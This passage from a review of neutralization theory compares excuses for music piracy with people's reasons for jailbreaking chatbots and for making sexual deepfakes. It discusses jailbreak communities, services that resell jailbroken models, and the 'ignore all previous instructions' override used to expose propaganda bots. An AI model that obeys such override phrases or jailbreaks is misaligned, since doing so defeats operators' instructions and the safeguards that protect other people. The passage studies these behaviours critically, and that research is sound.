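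The results for individual excuses are too inconsistent to support firm conclusions. In Smallridge and Roberts's survey, students who condemned the industry were less likely to have pirated music in the past month, whereas Siponen and colleagues had found condemnation to be one of the two excuses associated with piracy. Fewer than 9 percent of the 4,000 students Smallridge and Roberts invited replied, and only 14 of the final sample had pirated a game in the past month.

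### How strong is the link?

Lowry and colleagues combined the results of studies with 126,622 participants in total and found an average correlation of 0.24 between excuses and piracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so excuses accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in piracy between people.

That was slightly more than for expected punishment, which had a correlation of −0.18 with piracy and accounted for about 3 percent of the variation. The margins of error overlap, so excuses may not matter more than punishment. Low self-control had the highest correlation, at 0.48, but that figure is suspect because studies that used imagined scenarios put it at 0.95, which Lowry and colleagues thought was more likely a fault in the methods than a real effect.

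The results behind the average also differed widely. Lowry and colleagues estimated that about 99 percent of the variation between the results on excuses reflected real differences rather than chance. They found that excuses mattered more for software than for music, films and games, while Morris and Higgins had found the opposite.

Nearly all these studies are one-off surveys and few are experiments, so it is unclear whether excuses come before or after piracy, just as the order is unclear in research on delinquency. Most piracy researchers assume the excuses come first. Kos Koklič and Kukar-Kinney (2026), in *Digital piracy through the lens of moral intensity and risk perception*, assumed instead that people pirate and then justify it. In 2023 they surveyed 625 American and 514 Slovenian adults. A quarter of the Americans and almost two thirds of the Slovenians had ever downloaded illegally,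 and only these people were asked about their excuses. Those who had downloaded more in the past month also made more excuses, with correlations of 0.37 in the United States and 0.26 in Slovenia.

Kos Koklič and Kukar-Kinney concluded that piracy came before the excuses, but they had assumed that order in their model. Their correlations are not far from the average Lowry and colleagues found in studies that mostly assumed the opposite order.

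Kos Koklič and Kukar-Kinney asked people how much damage they thought illegal downloading did to society and how unacceptable they thought other people found it. Those who gave higher ratings downloaded less and made considerably fewer excuses. How risky pirates thought downloading was for themselves was not reliably related to how much they downloaded. However, the questions about risk were mainly about faulty files and damaged computers, so this result is little evidence about fear of the law.

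### The American lawsuits

The record industry first tried to close the file-sharing services. A court case shut down Napster in 2001, but Gnutella, Kazaa and Grokster soon took its place. In the summer of 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced that it would sue individual users instead. Naraine (2003) reported in *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* that Kazaa lost 15 percent of its visitors within about a week, before the RIAA had filed any of these lawsuits.

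The first 261 lawsuits came in September 2003, and there were 382 by December. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reported that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent that spring to 14 percent in November and December. If the lawsuits caused this drop, a few hundred of them had a very large effect.

Some of the decline probably came from people becoming less willing to admit to downloading. Pew Research Center raised this possibility and published figures from comScore, a company that measured which programs people were running on their computers. Between November 2002 and November 2003, Kazaa lost 15 percent of its users, and three other programs lost between 9 and 59 percent. The surveys and the software figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but only one of the four programs lost as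 large a share of its users as the surveys suggested. Paid music services were also expanding that autumn, which gave people another reason to stop using these programs.

In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked the files that 2,056 Kazaa users were sharing in 2003 and 2004, so their results did not depend on users reporting honestly. Users initially shared less after the legal threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones. But plenty of music was still available. One shared copy can supply any number of downloaders, so a large fall in the number of people sharing may make little difference to someone looking for a song.

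The lawsuits had an effect, which is remarkable given how unlikely a downloader was to be sued. Pew Research Center estimated that about 35 million Americans were downloading music in the spring of 2003. With 382 lawsuits, the chance of being sued by the end of the year was roughly 1 in 92,000. Some people reportedly settled for as much as $10,000, but even at that price the expected cost to an average downloader was about 11 cents. The risk was higher for the people the RIAA targeted, who shared at least 1,000 files each, but everyone else was responding to publicity.

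Publicity could also undo the effect. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that piracy rose again after the industry publicly confirmed what the student with 20 songs had guessed, that only major offenders were in danger.

By 2008, some sharing had moved to private channels. EFF (2008), a campaign group critical of the lawsuits, described fans swapping iPods, burning discs and sending each other large files through private online storage. EFF had an interest in showing that the lawsuits had failed, and its examples don't establish how many people switched. But a study that tracks only Kazaa would not count any sharing that moved to these methods.

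### Sweden's law

The best evidence on enforcement comes from Sweden, where a law known as IPRED, after the European directive behind it, took effect on April 1, 2009. Copyright holders who had evidence that their work was being pirated from a particular internet address could now ask a court to make the internet provider identify the user. Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 40 percent overnight.

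Adermon and Liang used the Swedish law as a natural experiment, comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland. In their published study, *Piracy and music sales* (2014), they estimated that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16 percent over the first six months and raised music sales by 36 percent. Piracy must have fallen by more than 16 percent, because the traffic included everything else people did online. If file sharing made up half of all traffic, for example, a 16 percent fall in the total would mean a 32 percent fall in file sharing.

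Unlike the American figures, traffic data don't depend on people answering truthfully, and they still include people who switch to another file-sharing program. They don't capture friends copying each other's discs, but the rise in music sales suggests that many people did replace piracy with purchases.

One possible complication is that the operators of The Pirate Bay, a huge file-sharing site based in Sweden, were on trial that spring. A court found four of them guilty on April 17. The trial may well have made the new law more frightening, but it began in February, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop on the day the law took effect.

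After six months, the effects had almost disappeared. Adermon and Liang think this was probably because enforcement was weak. When their first paper came out in 2010, there had been only a few cases, all were under appeal, and no internet provider had yet had to hand over a name. Several providers had promised to destroy records identifying their customers. The Pirate Bay was still running despite the convictions. Swedes had overestimated the risk in April and seem to have corrected their estimate by the autumn, much as drivers do after a publicized crackdown on drunk driving.

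The law also annoyed people who had never accepted the rule. In June 2009, the Pirate Party, which campaigned only on this issue, won 7 percent of the Swedish vote and a seat in the European Parliament.

The Swedish figures can also be used to test the excuse that piracy harms nobody. Adermon and Liang estimated in 2010 that each 1 percent fall in piracy raised sales of physical music by 0.72 percent and digital music by 1.31 percent. They found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs. So the excuse was false for music but may have been closer to the truth for films.

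Earlier American research was less clear. One economist had found that file sharing hurt popular albums and helped obscure ones, as some of Moore and McMullan's students claimed. Another team had found that only the less popular albums suffered. A student in 2009 could therefore have reasonably argued that he was helping small bands. This was an excuse rather than his reason if he would have kept downloading even if the evidence had gone against him, but no survey included that question.

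### France's warnings

France tried a gentler method with its 2009 HADOPI law. Illegal file sharers received a warning for each of the first two offenses, and the penalties after a third could include losing internet access. An AI provider that warns users before suspending them takes a fairly similar approach.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues, in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes music sales in France with those in other European countries. They estimated that growing awareness of France's anti-piracy law raised French sales by 22 to 25 percent. The effect was larger in genres that people pirated heavily, as one would expect if former pirates were now paying.

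Almost immediately, Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) used iPhone data to challenge an early version of the study. The objection is reasonable, because if the French were buying iPhones faster than their neighbors, they would probably have bought more from iTunes with or without a new law. The difference between genres partly answers it, since it isn't obvious why new phones would especially increase sales of heavily pirated music. But the people buying iPhones may have had different tastes from everyone else.

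The music industry's involvement is also a reason for caution. Danaher and colleagues disclosed that four record labels had supplied the data, and that the industry's international trade body had paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. They said they did the research independently. The labels were the obvious source for sales figures, so this doesn't discredit the study, but the industry had been lobbying for laws like HADOPI and the result suited it.

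A bigger limitation is that the French study measured sales rather than piracy. Some people may have bought more music while pirating as much as before, and others may have stopped pirating without buying anything. The study therefore can't show how many people stopped pirating because of the warnings.

### Persuasion, copy protection and paid services

The film and music industries also tried to persuade people that piracy was wrong, partly through advertisements that compared downloading to stealing CDs. Moore and McMullan's interviews suggest why this comparison might fail. Almost all the students condemned shoplifting but kept downloading, so they evidently thought the two were different. Simply telling them the two are the same gives them no reason to change their minds.

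Siponen and colleagues recommended arguing against the excuses that predicted piracy in their survey. They also recommended appealing to shame, because people who expected to feel ashamed were less inclined to pirate, whereas the threat of formal punishment made no difference. Morris and Higgins suggested teaching students about the harm piracy does. These ideas are plausible, and the recent American and Slovenian results on perceived harm fit them. But these researchers inferred them from surveys, and none tested a lesson or message on anyone.

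Some anti-piracy messages might even encourage piracy. In Smallridge and Roberts's survey, "everyone does it" was the excuse most closely linked with willingness to pirate music and films. Record companies had good political reasons to announce that millions of people were pirating music, but in doing so they gave people evidence for that excuse.

Copy protection can cause resentment too. Smallridge and Roberts give the example of a single-player game that has to stay connected to the internet to keep checking that the player has paid. Only a few skilled people need to remove the protection before anybody can download a copy without this nuisance, so pirates get a better product than paying customers. Smallridge and Roberts cite research by economists suggesting that excessive protection may increase piracy. In their own survey, defiance of copy protection was the excuse most closely linked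 with willingness to pirate games.

Offering people a good legal product avoids this problem. In Sweden, only the rise in digital music sales lasted beyond six months. Adermon and Liang took this as a sign that better legal alternatives might be the way to reduce piracy. Perhaps some people tried a paid service because they feared the law, then kept using it because they liked it.

Something similar may have happened in the United States. In November 2003, two months after the first lawsuits, 3.2 million Americans visited Napster, which had just reopened as a paid service, and 2.7 million visited iTunes. Because the lawsuits and the paid services arrived together, we can't tell how much effect either would have had alone.

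Pirates may be unusually good customers for such services. Smallridge and Roberts cite a 2013 study in which pirates bought about 30 percent more digital music than other people did. This suggests that many pirates were willing to pay for something, though not that piracy leads to purchases, since keen listeners probably do more of both. A legal service can also remove a person's reason for breaking the rule. One of Moore and McMullan's students downloaded television programs because he had no video recorder, when the studios were starting to put their programs online for anyone to watch.

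### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Piracy is most comparable to AI policy violations that mainly cost the provider money, such as reselling access or using a service from a blocked region. In both cases, the person who loses out is far away, the loss from any one user is tiny, and the company is rich and often unpopular. Someone who shares a paid account with a friend could make almost the same excuses as a music pirate. The research gives some reason to expect that excuses for these violations will be common but only weakly related to who breaks the rules, and that a frightening announcement will work for a few months at most unless the company follows it up.

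Jailbreaking also spreads the way piracy does. One person with skill and patience finds a method that works, and others can easily copy it. Deterring 99 percent of users may therefore achieve little if the remaining 1 percent publish their methods. Unlike a record company, which can't recall a song once it is on a million computers, an AI provider can often change its system so that a published method stops working for everyone. Providers can't do this for models that people download and run on their own machines.

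The biggest difference from piracy enforcement is that an AI provider handles every request. A Swedish record company had to find an IP address used for infringement, go to court and wait for an internet provider to identify the customer. A chatbot can refuse a request within a second, before any harm occurs and without anyone being punished. Providers also act against far more people. The RIAA sued 382 people in the first four months of its lawsuits against file sharers, whereas Anthropic bans millions of accounts, though not always for misuse.

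This doesn't guarantee better deterrence, because users get quick feedback too. Swedes took about six months to discover that nothing happened to file sharers. A chatbot user can find out in an afternoon which violations the system misses, and after that, stern warnings in the usage policy won't worry him much. He also has less to lose than a student facing a settlement of several thousand dollars.

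A lawsuit affects the person accused, but an AI filter that refuses too much affects every user, including a novelist who only wants a murder scene. She is like a customer whose copy-protected game won't run without an internet connection. If copy protection is a fair guide, some users in her position will come to see bypassing the filter as a justified protest, and they will be more persuasive than people with worse motives.

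The comparison with piracy is much weaker where the harm is serious. Each pirated album does about the same damage, so an average across thousands of pirates is informative. AI misuse ranges from an unauthorized essay to fraud and weapons development, and someone who would do the first may be horrified by the others. We can therefore learn very little from research on students and music about people who would attempt the worst of these. AI providers also can't always offer a legal substitute, as the music industry eventually did. A provider could give a researcher permission to test a model's safeguards, but it has no acceptable substitute for someone who wants to defraud pensioners.

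Some AI misuse also has a victim whom the user knows by name. The students who downloaded albums but wouldn't steal a CD may have been thinking of the shopkeeper as a victim, though they may equally have been afraid of getting caught. Music pirates told themselves that an artist wasn't selling many records anymore and wouldn't notice the loss. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate probably couldn't dismiss the harm to her that way and would need a different excuse. Because a single image can hurt her badly, a measure that reduced such cases by 16 percent for six months would be a failure.

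## What reasons do people give for jailbreaking chatbots?

People who jailbreak chatbots tend to say they do it out of curiosity, for fun, or to get an answer the chatbot wouldn't give them. These are motives, whereas music pirates mostly gave researchers an excuse, which was that they were doing no harm. Researchers have learned much more about jailbreakers' motives than about how they excuse themselves.

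### A survey of British users

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides the best estimate of how many people try jailbreaking. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert invited these regular users to a longer survey and analyzed the answers of 906, after excluding people who failed a quality check or finished implausibly fast.

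Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever deliberately refused to answer a question or do a task. Those who had been refused then said whether they had ever tried to get the chatbot to produce something it had refused. 231 people had tried, about half of them only once.

Those 231 people make up 25 percent of the 906 regular users, 28 percent of the 834 who answered the question about refusals, and 68 percent of the 338 who answered the question about getting past one. The 25 percent figure measures how common the behavior was among regular users. The 68 percent figure shows that most people tried again after a chatbot refused them, but it doesn't apply to users in general. Most of the other three quarters of regular users said a chatbot had never refused them anything, so the lower figure doesn't show that they respected refusals. If chatbots had refused more often, more people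 would probably have tried to get around the refusals.

Grosse and Ebert also defined jailbreaking very broadly, as any attempt to get an output after a refusal, whether or not it worked and whether or not the request broke a rule. This includes both someone who reworded an innocent question about medicine and someone who copied a jailbreak from a forum to get help with a fraud. They chose the broad definition partly because people may do this without knowing it has a name, and they suggest "exploring a new technology" might describe most of it better. The share of users who had knowingly tried to defeat a safeguard was probably well below 25 percent.

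Three motives were almost equally common: exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (129 people), entertainment (121), and getting information (120). Many people chose more than one. These were the only options apart from "other", and the first was added after volunteers who tested the questionnaire suggested it. There was no option for "the rule is stupid" or "the company has no right to stop me", so the survey can't show how many people were protesting.

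Two people wrote in reasons of their own. One was writing a book and had run into trouble over a gory scene. The other said the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". This could have been an excuse, or the chatbot might have refused a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask what people had requested, so we can't tell which. If the chatbot was mistaken, this user had no wrongdoing to neutralize, but also had less reason to trust the next refusal.

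Women made up 42 percent of the sample but only 26 percent of those who had tried to get around a refusal. People who considered themselves good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But none of the traits Grosse and Ebert measured predicted jailbreaking when analyzed together, so the survey doesn't identify a typical jailbreaker.

### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Interviews can explore people's reasons in more detail than a four-minute questionnaire. In December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They started with the people who were most active in open online discussions and asked each of them to suggest others. Some participants worked for Microsoft or Google, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked the models in their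 own time.

Most participants jailbroke chatbots for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two finding out. Many were also worried about AI. One wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI didn't have the technology under control. Some had more self-interested motives, such as attention or work. One got ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another admitted he hoped someone would hire him to jailbreak chatbots for a living.

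A person can have several of these motives at once. Someone may sincerely worry about unsafe AI and also enjoy the attention he gets for showing that a model is unsafe, so it would be unfair to dismiss his worry as an excuse just because he enjoyed himself.

Participants disagreed about what counted as harm, but Inie and colleagues noticed two distinctions in their answers: whether the user had meant to produce something harmful, and whether the output affected anybody else. One participant said that if a private chatbot says something rude and only the user sees it, "who cares, right?", but he did care about social media bots that people had tricked into insulting strangers. He also described a children's story website that produced pictures of beheadings after someone exploited a weakness in it.

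This is a sensible way to think about rude jokes, but it works badly for information that someone could act on, because a user who tells himself "only I saw it" overlooks what he might do with it. When Inie and colleagues sorted the harms that participants mentioned, they put recipes for drugs and ideas for crimes under outputs that affect the user, because he is the one who receives them. But a crime usually has a victim, and the researchers acknowledged that an output can help one person while potentially harming another.

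Publishing a jailbreak also affects other people, even if its inventor only used it for jokes. Only one participant described negative feedback for posting online, a single complaint that he was making jailbreaking fashionable.

The study's conclusion that the activity is non-malicious is weaker than it sounds. The researchers named the activity "LLM red teaming", defined red teaming as non-malicious, and recruited people who shared their work openly. They conceded that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Only four of the 28 participants used the more respectable term "red teaming" themselves.

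### People who have a reason to hide

In 2022, amateurs who posted flaws online often gave companies useful information. Companies had few professional testers for language models, and one participant thought the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. Since then, companies have built their own testing teams, some pay outsiders through bug bounties, and OpenAI's policy forbids unsolicited testing. These changes make it harder for uninvited jailbreakers to argue that companies need them.

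Other people now sell jailbroken chatbots to criminals. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) described Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that advertised "no filters, no guardrails". Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. It had five publicly listed price tiers and appeared in Google searches. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported on Luciferus, a similar subscription that the security company Sophos found could generate malware.

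A customer of these services doesn't need to be curious about language models or skilled at manipulating them, and has good reason to turn down an interview. People who post jailbreaks under a name that others recognize want an audience, so they need reasons it will accept. Those who expect disapproval or arrest keep quiet. The 28 interviews therefore provide plenty of evidence about enthusiasts but almost none about fraudsters, who may have quite different excuses or none. The British survey was anonymous and reached ordinary users, but some respondents may still have withheld embarrassing answers.

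### What earns status in jailbreaking communities

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They used an algorithm to group similar prompts, and called the resulting 131 clusters "jailbreak communities", though these are groups of texts rather than people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts.

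The prompts they studied came from 803 accounts, 79 percent of which shared a jailbreak only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the most productive posted 36 over about eight months. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum that Reddit has since closed, 183 accounts posted jailbreaks, equivalent to about 1.4 percent of its 13,500 members. Most of the rest presumably came to read or copy, so a few people supplied many others, as in music piracy.

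Even the people who supply jailbreaks may not be especially sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chatbot conversations, including in communities devoted to jailbreaking.

Members of these communities mainly admire jailbreaks that work. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under a new jailbreak were often about whether it worked. Fortune (2023) described the website Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted prompts up or down according to how well they worked. The site's founder compared getting past a refusal to unlocking the next level of a video game. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, thinks rankings like these have produced "something like a canon", and treats jailbreaks as a form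 of creative resistance to algorithms.

Scoring jailbreaks by effectiveness doesn't reward restraint, so one that gets a model to swear could receive as many votes as one that gets it to help with malware. Some groups say that character also matters. According to the podcast Latent Space, which interviewed the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, his 28-person collective vets members for both skill and integrity and believes in "radical transparency". It is hard to judge from an interview how strictly the collective vets for integrity.

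Other jailbreakers prefer secrecy. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9 percent of the jailbreaks it collected to Discord, a chat service where many groups are invitation-only. Some of the Discord users whom Shen and colleagues studied asked others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection. That request is reasonable if they want the jailbreaks to keep working, but it is very hard to reconcile with a claim to be making AI safer, because the company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

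### How newcomers might learn excuses

Criminologists have long suspected that people learn excuses from one another. Kaptein and van Helvoort trace the idea partly to Donald Cressey, who found in a 1953 study that embezzlers talked themselves into the crime with phrases such as "only borrowed the money". Sykes and Matza then tried to explain how delinquents learned such phrases.

Jailbreaking forums seem like a good place to learn reasons for jailbreaking chatbots. Someone looking there for a working prompt will probably also read complaints about censorship. On the Reddit forums for Character.AI, a service where users chat with fictional characters, people give each other advice and debate who is responsible for what a chatbot says. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that they typically blamed the user, the company or whoever created the character. A newcomer who wants to deny responsibility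 can therefore blame the company or the character's creator.

However, researchers don't seem to have followed newcomers long enough to see whether any of this changes their minds. People who already think filters are censorship may be the ones who seek out such forums.

### Adults who want their chatbot back

Users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, have a different grievance from hobbyists. *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts how the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Many users posted on Reddit about grief and betrayal, and within weeks the company began to reverse the change. These users were upset about losing something they were used to, and hadn't set out to test anyone's limits.

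Later complaints are similar. One user quoted in *Technically Love* (2026) wondered whether the filter had become stricter, because the bot had allowed sex the month before and now wouldn't allow a kiss on the neck. The study found that posters often recommended platforms with looser moderation and that several couldn't reach anyone at the company. An adult can switch to a service that allows erotic chat without breaking any rules. If he stays and tries to bypass the filter, he is breaking the rules, but he can fairly say that nobody explained the change or listened to his objection.

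The same study shows why a company might want the filter. Many users complained that their companions made sexual advances they hadn't asked for, and some worried about children seeing explicit material. Some adults may want the filter that annoys others, and the company may not know which users are adults.

### Jailbreaking a propaganda bot

Some people try to jailbreak chatbots they never chose to use. *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses social media users who suspect that an account posting political propaganda is a language model. They try to get the account to ignore its instructions and do something irrelevant, such as post a cupcake recipe. If it does, everyone reading the thread can see that no human is behind it.

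Day and colleagues call jailbreaking suspected bots a form of peace building, because it exposes a fake consensus without silencing anyone. Mistaking a real person for a bot does little harm, since the person will just be puzzled by the request. But their short conceptual paper has no data on whether the tactic changes readers' minds, and its example is an unverified screenshot. They also warn that a bot that resists may look more human.

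The person exposing the bot could be accused of two neutralizations, an appeal to higher loyalties and a denial of the victim, since he thinks the bot's operator deserves it. Both seem justified if he is right about the account, because the operator has no good claim to go on deceiving people. This is also jailbreaking only in a loose sense, since the user is trying to override the operator's instructions, and AI companies' safeguards aren't meant to prevent cupcake recipes.

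### When the usual claims are excuses

The table pairs each of five common claims with the neutralization technique it most resembles. The matches are approximate. Nobody has counted how many jailbreakers make each claim or tested whether believing it leads people to jailbreak.

| Claim | Closest technique | When it is an excuse | When it is a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's only text" | Denial of injury | Someone will use the text against another person, as with a threat or a scam email | Nobody but the user will read it or act on it |
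| "The information is public" | Denial of injury | The chatbot does work that a would-be attacker couldn't easily do himself | A quick search gives the same answer |
| "Filters are censorship" | Condemnation of the condemners | The request would hurt somebody, whatever the company's motives | The filter blocks harmless material, and the user objects when it blocks other people too |
| "I'm helping safety" | Appeal to higher loyalties | He hides the flaw from the company or gives it to people who will misuse it | He has permission, or he reports a real flaw and takes care that nobody gets hurt |
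| "I'm an adult who pays" | Metaphor of the ledger | The output affects somebody else | It affects only him, and the rule exists only to protect him from himself |

Providers should consider changing a rule or filter when users have a good reason for jailbreaking a chatbot, but not when users are only making excuses. Users with a good reason are still bound by the provider's policy.

The claim that information is public is the hardest to assess, because it is often partly true. In the Latent Space interview, Pliny makes a stronger version of it, regarding guardrails as "security theater" because anybody can instead use openly available models that are close behind the restricted ones. If he is right, a refusal mostly inconveniences honest people. The sale of services like Kriminal gives his argument some support, since determined criminals can use those instead. But it also suggests that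 an unrestricted chatbot gives them something an ordinary search can't, or they would have no reason to pay for it. And some people who would misuse an answer aren't determined enough to look for another supplier.

People who complain about censorship often sincerely disagree with AI companies' decisions. Podcast Insider's *The AI jailbreakers*, a summary of a Guardian podcast, quotes a description of people who see those decisions as "a kind of information jail". If their objection is sincere, they should object just as much when a chatbot refuses to write an argument they dislike.

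Someone who says he jailbreaks chatbots to improve safety can be judged by what he does with the flaws he finds. Reporting a flaw privately gives the company time to respond. Publishing it may put pressure on a company that ignores reports, though this argument was more persuasive when there were few official channels. Publishing also lets everyone else use the method. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* warns that a new and complex attack could spread rapidly after publication, and that academic researchers may be the only people producing such attacks. An academic researcher's good intentions therefore don't guarantee that publishing improves safety.

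An adult who pays for a chatbot can reasonably complain if the company removes a feature he bought, and he can ask for a refund or switch to another company. But paying gives him no claim over other people, so a subscriber who wants insults to send to his former girlfriend has no more right to them than someone using the free version.

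## How do people excuse making sexual deepfakes of others?

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or having sex. Many people make them without that person's permission, using "nudify" apps built for this purpose. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for a laugh can often say that nobody else was affected. People who make sexual deepfakes have plenty of excuses too, even though they have picked a victim, often somebody they know.

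### How many people do it, and what they say they want

*AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States through a market research company. According to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), 3.2 percent said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of other people without permission. The rate was 6.1 percent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States. The researchers may have weighted the overall figure by each country's adult population, which gives about 3.2 percent, whereas a simple average of the three rates is 4.1 percent.

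People who made the images most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while those who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Some 22 percent of creators and 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12 percent of creators and 20 percent of sharers did it for money. The most common targets were current and former sexual partners.

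These percentages probably come from a few hundred people at most. People also find it easier to tell a survey they did it "for fun" than "to ruin her", so the true share with malicious motives could well be higher.

### Interviews with ten perpetrators

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, the criminologist Asher Flynn and three colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company invited people from its database, and participants received a small payment. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and their ages ranged from 22 to 53. All ten had both made and shared sexual deepfakes.

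Nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. People ashamed of what they had done or afraid of the police had good reason to ignore it, particularly as the Australian government was then debating a new law on sexual deepfakes. The ten who agreed may therefore have been unusually comfortable with their behavior.

Flynn and her colleagues found four motives. Perpetrators talked about curiosity, impressing or amusing their friends, and hurting someone, usually a former partner. Only victims mentioned money. Four of them described strangers who threatened to send fake images to the victims' friends unless the victims paid.

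### "It was a joke" and "it isn't real"

One man, whom the researchers call Luca, made deepfake videos of his friends having sex with other men and showed them at stag parties because he thought they were funny. Another, Idris, made deepfake images of a friend whom the group already teased for seeming gay. Idris distinguished harmful deepfakes, which people make maliciously and try to pass off as real, from ones "clearly done as a joke".

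The distinction has some merit, since a crude fake that fools nobody is less likely to make someone lose a job. But Idris was judging the image by his intentions, and the person in it may not have found it funny. One victim accepted that the man who targeted her was joking and had not meant to destroy her, but she still thought it had gone much too far.

The excuse that the image isn't real was also common on MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes that opened in 2018, days after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 148 discussions there. One member defined violence as bodily harm and concluded that "a video is not violence". Others argued that deepfakes were a new art form, or no different from older ways of editing photographs. Some said they would be happy for someone to make a deepfake of them, but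 their agreeing to it doesn't mean anyone else has.

A fake can do real damage even when the victim knows perfectly well that it's fake. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, describe a man who repeatedly paid blackmailers to keep fake sexual videos of him from his family. The videos were realistic, and in his culture the humiliation would have been severe. (Some commenters doubted the story and suspected that the videos were genuine.)

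### Blaming the victim

Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared sexual images of a member's former girlfriend. They took the originals from her account on OnlyFans, a site where people sell such pictures to subscribers. A couple of members objected, but the group decided she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. As Deon put it, "if you don't want something out there, you don't put it out there".

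This confuses two kinds of permission. She had agreed to let subscribers see particular pictures, not to let strangers alter them. Deon also admitted that the group hadn't really seen her side of it and didn't care. This is the weaker form of denial of the victim that Sykes and Matza described.

Eugene's excuse was that his victim deserved it. After his partner cheated on him and left, he set up fake dating profiles in the man's name and filled them with sexual deepfakes. "I wouldn't do this to just anyone," he said. He evidently accepted the rule but claimed an exception, as neutralization theory predicts.

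### Blaming the tool

Almost everyone found the images easy to make. Malik was surprised at how simple it was and found it "quite scary". Flynn and colleagues interpret such remarks as denying responsibility by blaming the technology.

Some people who said "it was easy" were probably making excuses, but the researchers had asked what tools they used, and that is a natural answer. It may also be true. If making a convincing fake still took weeks of work, a man with a passing grudge would probably give up, so it is reasonable to blame companies that removed that obstacle. Some developers refuse to remove it. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) includes an interview with one who had built a tool for making sexual images of invented people. His users' most common request was for a feature that would undress anybody in an uploaded photo, and he refused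 to add it.

None of this reduces the user's blame, because he still chooses whose photo to upload. In University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), the psychologist John Twomey criticizes people who blamed xAI's Grok for making explicit images, and headlines that said Grok had "apologised". Blaming the software leaves out the people who used it.

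Blaming the tool is also hard to combine with the pride that several perpetrators felt, because someone who wants credit for their skill can't easily say that the app did everything. Nova got "a little God like buzz" from seeing what they could create. Louis's friends were in awe and asked how he had done it.

### Harmful when other people do it

The perpetrators mostly agreed that sexual deepfakes could be harmful, but many denied that theirs were. Malik could see how an image might compromise somebody, but thought that in his situation "it was fine". Deon called his group's behavior "pretty immature, but not harmful". In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Flynn describes a "clear disconnect" between recognizing that the abuse is harmful and seeing the harm in one's own actions.

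People excuse making sexual deepfakes by defining harm in a way that excludes what they do. Those who make them as a joke can say that only malicious deepfakes are harmful, and those who make them of OnlyFans creators can say that only deepfakes of private people are. Telling such people that deepfake abuse is wrong may achieve very little, because they already agree and assume the message is for somebody else.

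The lack of consequences makes sexual deepfakes easier to excuse. None of the ten perpetrators had faced any legal penalty. Three of the victims had tried to report what happened, but the police took no action, and one victim was told just to delete the photo.

The gap was much smaller for the men who wanted revenge. Jesse sent deepfakes of a former girlfriend to groups of her colleagues and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he had been fully aware of the harm he might cause, which would have been hard to deny because he meant to hurt her. But he called the images "art", so he too seems to have wanted to make them sound more acceptable.

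### What differs from jailbreaking for fun

Curiosity and showing off are common motives for both jailbreaking chatbots and making sexual deepfakes, and people admire technical skill in both. But a jailbreaker can stop once his curiosity is satisfied, whereas all ten of the Australian perpetrators went on to share the images, which curiosity about the technology doesn't explain. Seven of them had also shared real intimate images without consent, so the novelty of AI can't have been the whole attraction.

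Luca and the jailbreakers also won approval for different things. Jailbreakers impress each other by outwitting a company. Luca enjoyed being the center of attention, and his friends laughed because someone they knew looked humiliated.

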